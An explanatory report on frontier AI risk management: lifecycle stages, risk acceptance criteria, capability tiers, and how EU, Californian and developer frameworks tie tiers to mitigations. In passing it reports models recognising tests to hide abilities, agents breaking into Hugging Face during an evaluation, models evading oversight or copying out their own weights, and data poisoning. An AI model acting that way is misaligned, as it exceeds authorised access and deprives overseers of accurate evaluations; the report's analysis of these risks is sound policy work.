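# Safety mitigations across the lifecycle of frontier AI models and the criteria for acceptable risk

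## Frontier models, their lifecycle and the idea of acceptable risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A single model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer, and the same abilities can help someone planning a cyberattack. Since 2023, governments and developers have come to agree that a developer should decide in advance how much risk it will accept from such a model, then apply enough protective measures to keep the model within that limit for as long as it exists. Most leading developers describe how they do this in a public safety framework. The rule they use to decide whether a risk is acceptable is called a risk acceptance criterion.

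Definitions of a frontier model differ. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets a threshold of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, including any later fine-tuning. Under the relative definition, a model drops out of the category once better ones appear, though it can do as much harm as before. A fixed threshold can miss a dangerous model trained with less compute.

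### The stages of a model's life

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages of development, from collecting data to monitoring a finished product. For managing risk, it also helps to look separately at testing, use inside the company and withdrawal. The stages overlap in practice because developers typically train a little, test, and train again.

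Developers start by collecting an immense number of examples from across the internet, removing duplicates and filtering out harmful material. If the filter misses instructions for growing a pathogen, the model may learn them. An outsider may also have planted examples that teach the model a behaviour its developer never intended, which is known as data poisoning. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) rate data filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to undo in models that anyone can download.

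Pretraining then runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which consists of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A thief who copies the weights has the whole model, even before customers can use it. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) classes such dangers as containment risks, which come from simply having a powerful model. Developers also do not know beforehand exactly which abilities training will produce. Anthropic compared this that year to a car industry in which any new car model might turn out to accelerate to supersonic speeds.

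In post-training, the developer makes the base model usable by training it on chosen examples and rewarding preferred answers. This stage teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but it also produces some unwanted habits. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the EU's code for developers of the most capable models, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues point out that some training data can lead a model to write out reasoning that does not reflect how it reached its answer. They add that training on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances harder to identify.

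Testers try to find out what the model can do and how it behaves, including under attack. They may miss something, and this has become more likely. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected. Tests can also cause harm. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework by mid-August.

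Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often begins before release. The model may write the company's code or run its experiments, and the Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, notes that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI. An employee, or an intruder with an employee's password, could misuse the model. The model could also get around the company's oversight, a risk that California's law requires large developers to address in their frameworks.

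Once a model is released, some users will look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past its safeguards. The developer's options for responding depend on the form of release. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, staff can tighten a filter or close an account. If the developer publishes the weights for download, it cannot take them back, and users can remove the safeguards. For this reason, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommends small or reversible releases before large or irreversible ones.

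Updates can invalidate an earlier risk assessment. Giving a model that only answers questions web access and the ability to run programs changes the risks it poses, even if its weights stay the same. The UK document therefore suggests a new risk assessment when a model gains tools or is fine-tuned further.

A model is still worth stealing after it is withdrawn, and under the EU Code the developer must guard its weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. Customers may also have built products on the model, so the UK government advises developers to warn them in advance that access could be reduced.

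Developers have begun to organise their published safeguards by lifecycle stage. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI described its measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has connected anyway.

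### What counts as risk

The EU's AI Act and the Code define risk by the probability of a harm and its severity. Combining the two into a single number can hide important differences. Suppose one risk has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing €100 million of damage, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing €100 billion. The expected damage is €10 million a year in both cases, but most people would worry more about the second risk, because a society can absorb the smaller loss and might not recover from the larger one. The Code does not require developers to multiply probability by severity, or to use numbers at all. A developer may express its estimate as a score such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood against impact, or a range of percentages and euros.

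Documents also differ on how bad an outcome must be before it counts as catastrophic. In 2023, Anthropic used the term for thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An accident that killed 200 people would easily meet California's threshold but fall far short of Anthropic's.

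Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose with no mitigations applied. Suppose that a model without safeguards could guide a biology student through producing a known pathogen. The developer trains it to refuse, filters its outputs and closes the accounts of people who keep asking. The residual risk is the chance that a determined user still finds a way through. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after pre-deployment tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In effect, the companies accepted the risk that remained with those safeguards in place.

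Those refusals and filters are safety mitigations because they make the model less likely to cause harm through its behaviour or use. Encrypting the stored weights is a security mitigation because it protects the model against theft, leakage or tampering. Neither can replace the other, since a thief can run stolen weights on another machine without the developer's output filter, and encryption does not stop a customer from jailbreaking the model. The distinction is less clear when the model itself is the security threat. Samwald and colleagues count AI models among possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees, and list sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) as a security measure against a model that copies out its own weights.

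Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. A model that can write a program to break into a server has that capability. Whether it would break into one unasked, because that was the quickest way to finish a task, depends on its propensity. To measure a capability, testers try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. To measure a propensity, they need the model to behave as it would in ordinary use, which is difficult if it can recognise a test.

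### The severe risks

Safety frameworks concentrate on a few risks that could hurt very many people. The EU Code fixes four that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a model might lower the barriers for an attacker or increase the damage
- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among powerful decision-makers
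- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Developers and lawmakers only partly agree on this list. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies by the independent evaluation group METR, found that the most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research. Of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic frameworks in force at the end of 2025, only Google's listed harmful manipulation. California's definition of catastrophic risk also omits it.

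Evidence for some of these dangers has grown stronger quickly. The Singapore Consensus of 2026 reports that models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that people can consistently get around the models' safeguards. New models also raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, which helps whichever attacker or defender acts on the findings first. Loss of control long seemed the most speculative of these dangers, but Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, cites loss-of-control incidents over the previous six months as a reason to treat once-hypothetical risks as concrete.

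### The cycle in the EU Code of Practice

The Code, which dates from July 2025, arranges the work in four steps:

1. Identify the severe risks that the model poses.
2. Analyse each of them.
3. Decide whether they are acceptable.
4. If they are not, apply mitigations and assess the risks again from step 1.

For example, a model may turn out to be very good at finding flaws in software. Cyber offence is on the fixed list, so the developer has to consider it whatever the tests show. The developer still has to write scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the model against hospitals. The developer then draws on tests of the model and on information not specific to it, such as past attacks and expert interviews, to work out how the model's ability could lead to harm and estimate how probable and severe that harm would be.

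Next, the developer compares the estimate with its acceptance criteria. It must leave a safety margin to allow for tests that understated the model's abilities, later improvements and safeguards that fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer may not proceed. It can withhold or restrict the release, for example by offering the strongest cyber functions only to customers whose identity it has checked. It then starts again with identification instead of repeating only the test that the model failed, because a mitigation can shift a risk as well as reduce it. For example, once access depends on a customer's identity, criminals have a reason to steal customers' accounts.

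Developers must carry out the full process at least before putting a model on the EU market, and again after certain later changes. In between, Samwald and colleagues provide for lighter checks at trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies, such as an amount of training compute, a stage of development or access to a new tool. The rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks covers development and use as well as sale. But a developer that chose its trigger points badly could use a model extensively in-house after only light checks.

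### From one company's policy to law

The approach began outside government, when the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, suggested that developers tie their precautions to their models' abilities. On 19 September 2023 Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish such a policy. It loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow when handling dangerous organisms, with stricter measures at each higher level. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to meet the corresponding level. It defined only the levels it expected to need soon, and described the exercise as "building the airplane while flying it". Anthropic later revised the policy, reaching version 3.4 in July 2026.

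The UK government published its own guide five weeks after Anthropic's policy, just before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The guide listed voluntary practices for companies to consider. It recommended that a developer set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific mitigations at each one and assess the residual risk afterwards. It also suggested borrowing risk acceptance criteria from other fields, where they are standard.

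This became an international promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai. They promised to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable and to proceed only if residual risk stayed below it, which in the extreme case would mean not developing or deploying the model at all. The UK government announced at the close of the summit that 27 nations had also agreed to work on shared thresholds. By METR's count, twelve developers had published policies by December 2025.

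The EU Code turned these promises into a detailed procedure, and developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. California followed with Senate Bill 53, enacted on 29 September 2025. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill the year before, and a California State Assembly analysis describes the new one as much narrower and reliant on transparency. The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and comply with a framework that includes their thresholds and mitigations. Both the Code and the Californian law leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

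## What a risk acceptance criterion is

A risk acceptance criterion is the rule a developer uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The developer has to set it before assessing the model, because a company that has just spent heavily on training has a strong incentive to find the risks acceptable. The rule also has to be specific. If it is "release the model only if the risk is low", two people could read the same test results and disagree about whether the model meets it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model.

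### Forms of criterion

Suppose a developer worries that its model could help someone build a biological weapon. It could write its criterion in at least four ways.

A risk acceptance criterion could limit the estimated risk, for example by requiring that a model's release not raise the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people by more than 1 in 100,000. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a limit a risk threshold. To apply one, the developer must decide which harms count, over what period, and how directly the model must contribute to them. Koessler et al. point out that a period of 12 months would suit a company's business cycle but could miss a weapons project that takes several years.

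A capability tier describes what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a known pathogen. It does not have to specify a probability or who will use the model. Most developers that publish a safety framework rely mainly on such tiers.

A limit on propensity caps how often a model does something undesirable. xAI, the developer of Grok, set two such limits in August 2025, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. The model could answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and could be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Such limits are easy to check, but these two do not look strict. If a model answers 1 in 20 restricted questions and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 different wordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.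 The institute noted that xAI had not tied either limit to a particular threat.

Finally, the developer could accept a duty to reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call ALARP. The developer keeps adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. ALARP sets no fixed level of risk, so a developer may have to do more when a better or cheaper safeguard becomes available.

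Koessler and colleagues treat thresholds for training compute, such as California's 10²⁶ operations, only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, because compute is too loosely related to risk to justify a release.

### Limits in other industries

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, combines fixed limits with ALARP. Its approach goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, and argued that they should be based on public opinion. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* records that the agency later extended the approach beyond nuclear power.

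HSE sorts risks into three bands. Above an upper limit, the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. Below a lower limit, the risk is "broadly acceptable", and following up-to-date good practice is normally enough. Between the two limits, the risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) builds on this approach. For the UK nuclear industry, Koessler and colleagues give an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 per plant per year for the death of a member of the public, and a lower limit of 1 in a million. HSE and the international nuclear and maritime bodies also use 1 in a million per year as a limit on an individual's risk of death.

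In the middle band, an operator has to answer two questions: what more can I do, and why have I not done it? The questions come from HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn guide for major chemical hazards. Cost is an acceptable reason for not doing more only if it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In 2008, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million. If a new alarm would prevent 0.2 deaths on average over its lifetime, its benefit would be £330,000, and the operator could not refuse to install it merely because it cost £400,000. The guide mentions a possible upper factor of 10, which would mean spending up to £3.3 million on the alarm where the risk was close to intolerable.

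Aviation has the best-known number. In the US, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where a figure like this comes from. The overall target is less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. Engineers assume that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each one gets a hundredth of the total:

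10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

These numbers are partly conventions. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. The acceptable frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Still, an airline passenger can find out how much risk the regulator allows.

Users of AI models usually cannot, for several reasons. Aircraft engineers have long records of how often parts fail, but an AI developer has few past disasters to count and would have to estimate how many people might attempt an attack and how far the model would help them. Governments keep some of that information secret. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that in US aviation the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. An AI developer would have to choose its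 own number, and in effect publish how many deaths it was prepared to risk. A published number would also make it easier for outsiders to show that the company had broken its own rule, which is probably another reason for leaving it out.

### What Measure 4.1 requires

The EU Code of Practice deals with acceptance criteria in Measure 4.1. It requires a developer to define risk tiers for each of the four severe risks on its fixed list. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for these tiers:

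- They must describe the model's capabilities. The developer may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable measures.
- They must be measurable.
- They must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

A developer may use another kind of criterion only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not on the fixed list. It therefore cannot replace its cyber tiers with a probability limit alone, but it can include a probability in those tiers.

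Because the framework must include a tier that none of the developer's models has reached, the developer has to define a higher tier if a model reaches the top one. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer has to explain its assumptions.

The developer must then describe how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and justify why this ensures that both are acceptable. This is the most demanding part of the measure, because tiers by themselves only sort models. A company could define three measurable tiers without explaining why a model just below the second is safe to release to everyone.

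However, the developer has to justify its tiers against a standard it largely sets itself. "Measurable" is also open to interpretation. When the Future of Life Institute compared the 2025 frameworks, it found no clear mapping from Anthropic's or OpenAI's tiers to specific tests. Both companies have since published newer documents.

### OpenAI's and Google's tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is the company's public account of how it meets the EU Code and California's law. It covers severe harms, including incidents in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These figures closely follow California's definition and set a minimum severity. OpenAI requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but attaches no probability to it, so the framework doesn't specify how likely such an incident may be before OpenAI would refuse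 to release the model.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, has two kinds of tier. At a Critical Capability Level, a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. At a Tracked Capability Level, added in that update, the possible harm is "significant" but not severe. Google does not define "severe" or "significant" numerically.

| Tier | Cyberattack | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
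|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Tier 1 | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or material help with attacks that use known methods | Gives minimal advantage over public information, or minor help to experts |
| OpenAI Tier 2 | Gives small organisations substantial help to attack on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Enables novices with a basic technical background to create known biological or chemical threats |
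| OpenAI Tier 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human help |
| Google Tracked Capability Level | None | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm |
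| Google Critical Capability Level | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |

OpenAI's tiers mostly describe what the model does and whom it helps. A tester can turn the second biological tier into something like an experiment by recruiting novices, giving some of them the model, and comparing how far each group gets with a harmless substitute task. Google's tiers also include the consequences, so its testers have to judge whether the extra help would add expected harm on a severe scale, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. Google's tiers are therefore closer to a limit on risk, though one without a number, and are harder to measure.

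Neither set fits Measure 4.1 perfectly. Google has only one Critical Capability Level for each type of misuse, so if a model reached the one for cyberattacks, Google would need to define another to have a tier the model hadn't reached. OpenAI defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, which is on the EU's fixed list. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI's document is a summary, so the full version it keeps for regulators may contain more. Google has an exploratory level for manipulation, which a model reaches if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

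Raman and colleagues propose an earlier threshold for weapons than OpenAI's second tier. They would treat the risk as intolerable once a model is substantially more useful for a malicious project than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. A detectable difference would not be enough. A model could reach this threshold well before it enabled a novice to complete such a project.

### Whether capability can stand in for risk

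Using capability tiers as acceptance criteria relies on an argument that developers seldom set out in full. It has five steps:

1. A model can contribute substantially to a severe harm only if it has certain capabilities.
2. By working through the main ways the harm could happen, the developer has identified those capabilities.
3. Tests reveal whether the model has them.
4. A model without them therefore poses an acceptable risk, whoever uses it.
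5. For a model that does have them, the safeguards attached to the tier reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Google comes close to stating the first four. It looks for the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm, and it considers a model acceptable to develop and deploy if the model is below every capability level.

The first step is convincing for harms such as biological weapons, since a model that has no knowledge of biology cannot teach it. It is weaker for harms that build up from many small effects, such as discrimination across millions of decisions. Testing each model alone could also understate the danger, because models can work together. Raman and colleagues cite research in which a group of open-source models did better on various tasks than single models with specialised training. The second step assumes that the developer has identified every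 important route to harm, and Koessler and colleagues consider a complete list extremely difficult to produce for a general-purpose technology. The third step depends on elicitation, which is harder if a model can detect that it is being tested.

In the fifth step, a model's capability is no longer enough to judge the risk. Low capability can be good evidence that a model is safe, but once a model can help with an attack, the size of the risk depends on how many people want to attack, whether they can use the model and how well society can defend itself.

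Take two models that can both guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The developer of the first serves it from its own computers to 100 users whose identity and work it has checked. The developer of the second publishes the weights, and 10 million people download them. Every figure here is invented, but the sums are easy to follow:

| | Vetted access | Free download |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 10 million |
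| Chance that a user attempts an attack in a year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected successful attacks per year | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 |

The two models are in the same tier, yet the second carries 10 million times the risk. Most of the difference comes from the number of users, and the rest comes from vetting and from filters that only the first developer can enforce. A criterion based only on capability would treat the models alike. Depending on where the developer drew the line, it would either block a useful service for a hundred scientists or allow a dangerous download.

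In practice, both companies look beyond the tier. Google considers the scope of a deployment when it judges residual risk, and accepts that small, private releases may pose much less risk than large, public ones. OpenAI also tailors its safeguards to the way it releases a model. This makes the approach workable, but it shifts the real decision from a tier defined in advance to a judgement about residual risk, for which neither company gives a number. For downloadable models, Raman and colleagues instead suggest setting the tier much lower, for instance halfway to the ability of a human expert.

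### The case for stating a risk limit

Koessler and colleagues argue that developers should say directly how much risk they will accept. A limit on deaths or economic damage addresses the harm that society cares about, whereas a developer who sets limits on capabilities may pick the wrong ones. Measuring risks in a common unit also makes them comparable. Otherwise, a company might spend heavily to keep one risk below 1 in a million while tolerating another of 1 in 1,000. They concede that risk estimates alone would expose this. A limit would also oblige developers to act on the estimates and make it harder to decide afterwards that the estimated risk is acceptable, however high it is. Regulators could also set a limit without prescribing safeguards that might soon be out of date.

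Raman and colleagues add that society cannot wait for good data about disasters it is trying to prevent. They ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, and they do not want companies to set them alone. In a survey they cite, between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

The two papers differ on when benefits can justify risk. Koessler and colleagues hold that a more beneficial technology can justify a looser limit. Raman and colleagues treat intolerable risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and allow regulators to weigh benefits only at lower levels of risk. Google gives itself more discretion, since it may find its protection of a model's weights adequate if it judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

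The main objection to a numerical limit is that nobody can estimate these risks well enough to use one. Koessler and colleagues largely accept this, and add that a limit could tempt companies to produce low estimates and present them as science. One remedy is to split the estimate between assessors so that none of them controls the final figure. For example, one assessor might judge how much the model helps with acquiring a pathogen, and another how much it helps with releasing it.

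They therefore recommend that developers use risk limits mainly to decide where to put capability tiers, and then rely mostly on the tiers. Suppose the limit is the one given earlier, an added risk of no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. If analysts think ten groups a year would attempt an attack with the model's help, the model may raise each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in a million. The developer then looks for the capability level at which the model would give that much help and puts the tier there. The result is fragile because it depends on the estimated number of groups, and if 100 would try, the tier allows ten times the risk limit.

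A decision is still possible under uncertainty if the rule takes the uncertainty into account. Raman and colleagues describe two ways to compare a test result with a limit. If the limit is a 5-percentage-point rise in novices' success rate, and a trial finds a rise of 2 points with a confidence interval from 0 to 6, the average is within the limit but the upper end is not. They recommend a larger trial in such a case.

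Other industries also have risks they cannot quantify. Britain's three bands cover such risks too, according to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, exempts certain cabin safety equipment from the usual probability analysis because evacuations vary too much to calculate the odds. The regulator requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. An AI developer could cite this as a precedent for using a criterion other than a probability. But aviation makes such exceptions within a system that has a numerical target, and the regulator decides when they apply.

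A capability tier does not remove this uncertainty. A developer that releases every model below a certain tier has implicitly judged the risk below that tier to be acceptable. A rough estimate of the risk, published with its assumptions, would let outsiders challenge that judgement. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method for producing such an estimate, which breaks an attack into steps, estimates how much AI changes each step and combines the results. Researchers have applied it to nine types of cyber risk. The same paper warns that a single score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, so a range would convey the uncertainty better than a number like 1 in 100,000.

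### Combining several risks into one verdict

Measure 4.1 calls for a judgement on the overall risk as well as on each individual risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that in their frameworks, developers mostly judge risks one at a time, and often omit or don't clearly explain how to combine them.

If a model poses five independent risks, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1 in 200. A developer might accept each risk but not the total. Aviation avoids this problem by setting a limit on the total risk and dividing it up. US regulators of rocket launches instead combined separate limits. They replaced limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is roughly their sum. They could do this because the three limits covered the same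 kind of harm, measured in the same unit. AI developers have no agreed total to divide, and they cannot add two capability tiers together.

The risks are also correlated. A new jailbreak might defeat the safeguards against both biological and cyber misuse, and a thief who copied the weights would get all of the model's dangerous capabilities. Treating these risks as independent could badly understate the chance of several disasters happening together. To estimate that chance, analysts would need to know how often safeguards fail for a shared reason, and there is little data on this.

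Different kinds of harm are also hard to measure in the same units. Deaths from a pandemic and losses from a cyberattack can go into a cost-benefit calculation if people agree on what a life is worth. It is much less clear how to add the manipulation of an election. A weighted sum is possible, but somebody has to choose the weights, and that choice could determine whether the overall risk is judged acceptable. Some industries let an improvement in one risk make up for a deterioration in another. Doing the same for AI would mean deciding how much extra cyber risk to accept in exchange for a reduction in biological risk.

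Ziosi and colleagues ask whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Under the Code it in effect does, because each risk has to be acceptable in its own right. The Code gives no method for the harder case, in which each risk is acceptable separately and the developer has to decide whether they are too high together.

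## How a risk tier determines which mitigations are required

A risk tier has no effect until the developer attaches a consequence to it. The EU Code therefore requires each safety framework to describe, at a high level, which safety and security mitigations the developer would need once a model reaches each tier. There are three main ways to make this link:

- A fixed list sets out in advance which safeguards go with which tier.
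- A required outcome specifies what the safeguards must achieve and lets the developer choose them.
- A required argument obliges the developer to make a convincing case that the model is safe enough, using whatever safeguards and evidence it can find.

Suppose a model can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen. If its tier sets a fixed list of mitigations, the developer has to apply those, for example an output filter, identity checks and encrypted weights. If the tier sets an outcome, the developer can use any mitigations that work, but has to make sure that a determined attacker can't get the model's help. If the tier requires an argument, the developer has to explain why the model will not make an attack significantly more likely, and somebody has to decide whether the explanation is good enough.

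### Fixed lists

Anthropic listed the mitigations required at each tier up to version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). A model that reached a capability threshold had to meet a corresponding AI Safety Level. All of the company's models at the time had to meet level 2. Level 2 included training models to be harmless, detecting misuse automatically, reviewing suppliers' security and paying outsiders who found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. A model had to meet level 3 if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon of mass destruction. Its safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and its weights had to be highly protected against thieves without state backing.

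With a list of required mitigations, a company's engineers know before the model exists what they will have to build, and its managers can't easily negotiate the requirements down when a release is due. Outsiders can also check whether each item is in place. Anthropic added a useful default of treating a model as having crossed a threshold unless its tests showed that the model was sufficiently far below it.

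However, a list can only cover dangers that people already understand. Version 2.2 left level 4 undefined, although Anthropic expected to need it for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. The company promised to describe the safeguards before training or deploying such a model, which would be hard to guarantee because the results of training are so unpredictable. Anthropic set no threshold for sophisticated cyberattacks and promised only ongoing assessment.

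A developer can also complete a list of mitigations without making a model safe. If the list only calls for an output filter, an ineffective one meets the requirement. Anthropic avoided this problem at level 3 by testing whether the safeguards worked, so its list already included required outcomes. It also included a required argument. For a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the policy called for level 3 security and an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels.

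### Required outcomes in the EU Code

Measure 5.1 of the Code requires developers to use appropriate safety mitigations to keep risk acceptable under their own criteria. The mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and suit how the developer releases the model. Adversarial pressure can come from jailbreaks or from fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals.

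The condition about release means that a safeguard can be enough for one model but not another. Refusal training may be enough for a model on the developer's own servers, where other safeguards back it up, but not for one whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

The measure gives eight examples of safety mitigations but does not assign them to lifecycle stages. The table puts each at its most typical stage, though several would fit more than one.

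| Stage | Examples from Measure 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Data preparation | Filtering and cleaning the training data |
| Training | Changing the model's behaviour, for instance by teaching it to refuse certain requests |
| Testing | Techniques that give strong quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour |
| Internal use | Emerging techniques, such as making the model's reasoning transparent or preventing it from undermining its other safeguards |
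| Release | Staging access, for instance by starting with vetted users or holding back the weights at first |
| After release | Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs |
| After release | Giving other organisations tools to reduce the risk |
| After release | Making interactions between AI agents safer, for instance through model identification or incident monitoring |

These are only examples, so a developer could in principle comply without using any of them. This helps the measure keep up with technology. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes adding activation classifiers, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse, to the safeguards for its GPT-5.6 models. Measure 5.1 does not mention such classifiers, but OpenAI could rely on them without an amendment.

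The drawback is that "appropriate" and "sufficiently" need interpretation. One developer might consider a safeguard robust if an expert needs a week to break it, while another might require a month. The developer makes this judgement first, then explains to the EU's AI Office how its mitigations satisfy the measure and where they fall short. A developer may also not discover that its safeguards are too weak until late tests, when delay is most expensive.

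Under the Code, the developer names the attackers its security protections must withstand, and an appendix lists measures it should take. The developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Combining a target outcome with a list of measures seems a good compromise in fields with well-established practices, such as computer security. A similar list of safeguards against jailbreaks would probably become outdated much faster.

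Measure 4.2 enforces these requirements by allowing a developer to develop, market or use a model only if the risks are acceptable. If the developer can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must act before proceeding. A company that expects its next round of training to push a model into a higher tier therefore can't wait for the test results before acting. If the model is already on the market, the company may have to withdraw or recall it.

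### Pairing a measure of risk with a measure of control

A developer can make "sufficiently robust" checkable by attaching numbers to it. Risk managers do this with pairs of indicators. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous something would be without protection, and a key control indicator measures how well the protection works. If the risk indicator reaches X, the control indicator must reach Y. The developer chooses X and Y to keep the residual risk within its limit.

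Take the limit from the previous section, an added risk of no more than 1 in 100,000 a year, and assume again that ten groups a year would attempt a biological attack with the model's help. Suppose trials suggest that the model without safeguards would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. The added risk would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is 100 times the limit. The safeguards therefore have to stop 99 out of 100 groups:

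10 groups × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per year

The risk indicator here is the increase in a group's chance of success, and the control indicator is the share of skilled attackers who get past the safeguards. The developer could estimate the risk indicator by running a trial in which novices use a version of the model that never refuses. It could estimate the control indicator by hiring a red team, testers who attack the safeguards as a criminal would.

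The advantage of the pair is that the safeguards have to improve along with the model. If the next model raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 5,000, the safeguards may let only 1 in 200 attackers through. A fixed list of mitigations would change only if the model crossed into a new tier.

But the control indicator is hard to establish. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 attackers succeed, the developer would need about 300 independent red-teamers to try and all of them to fail. An average can also be misleading, because if someone publishes a jailbreak that works for everybody, all ten groups may get through at once.

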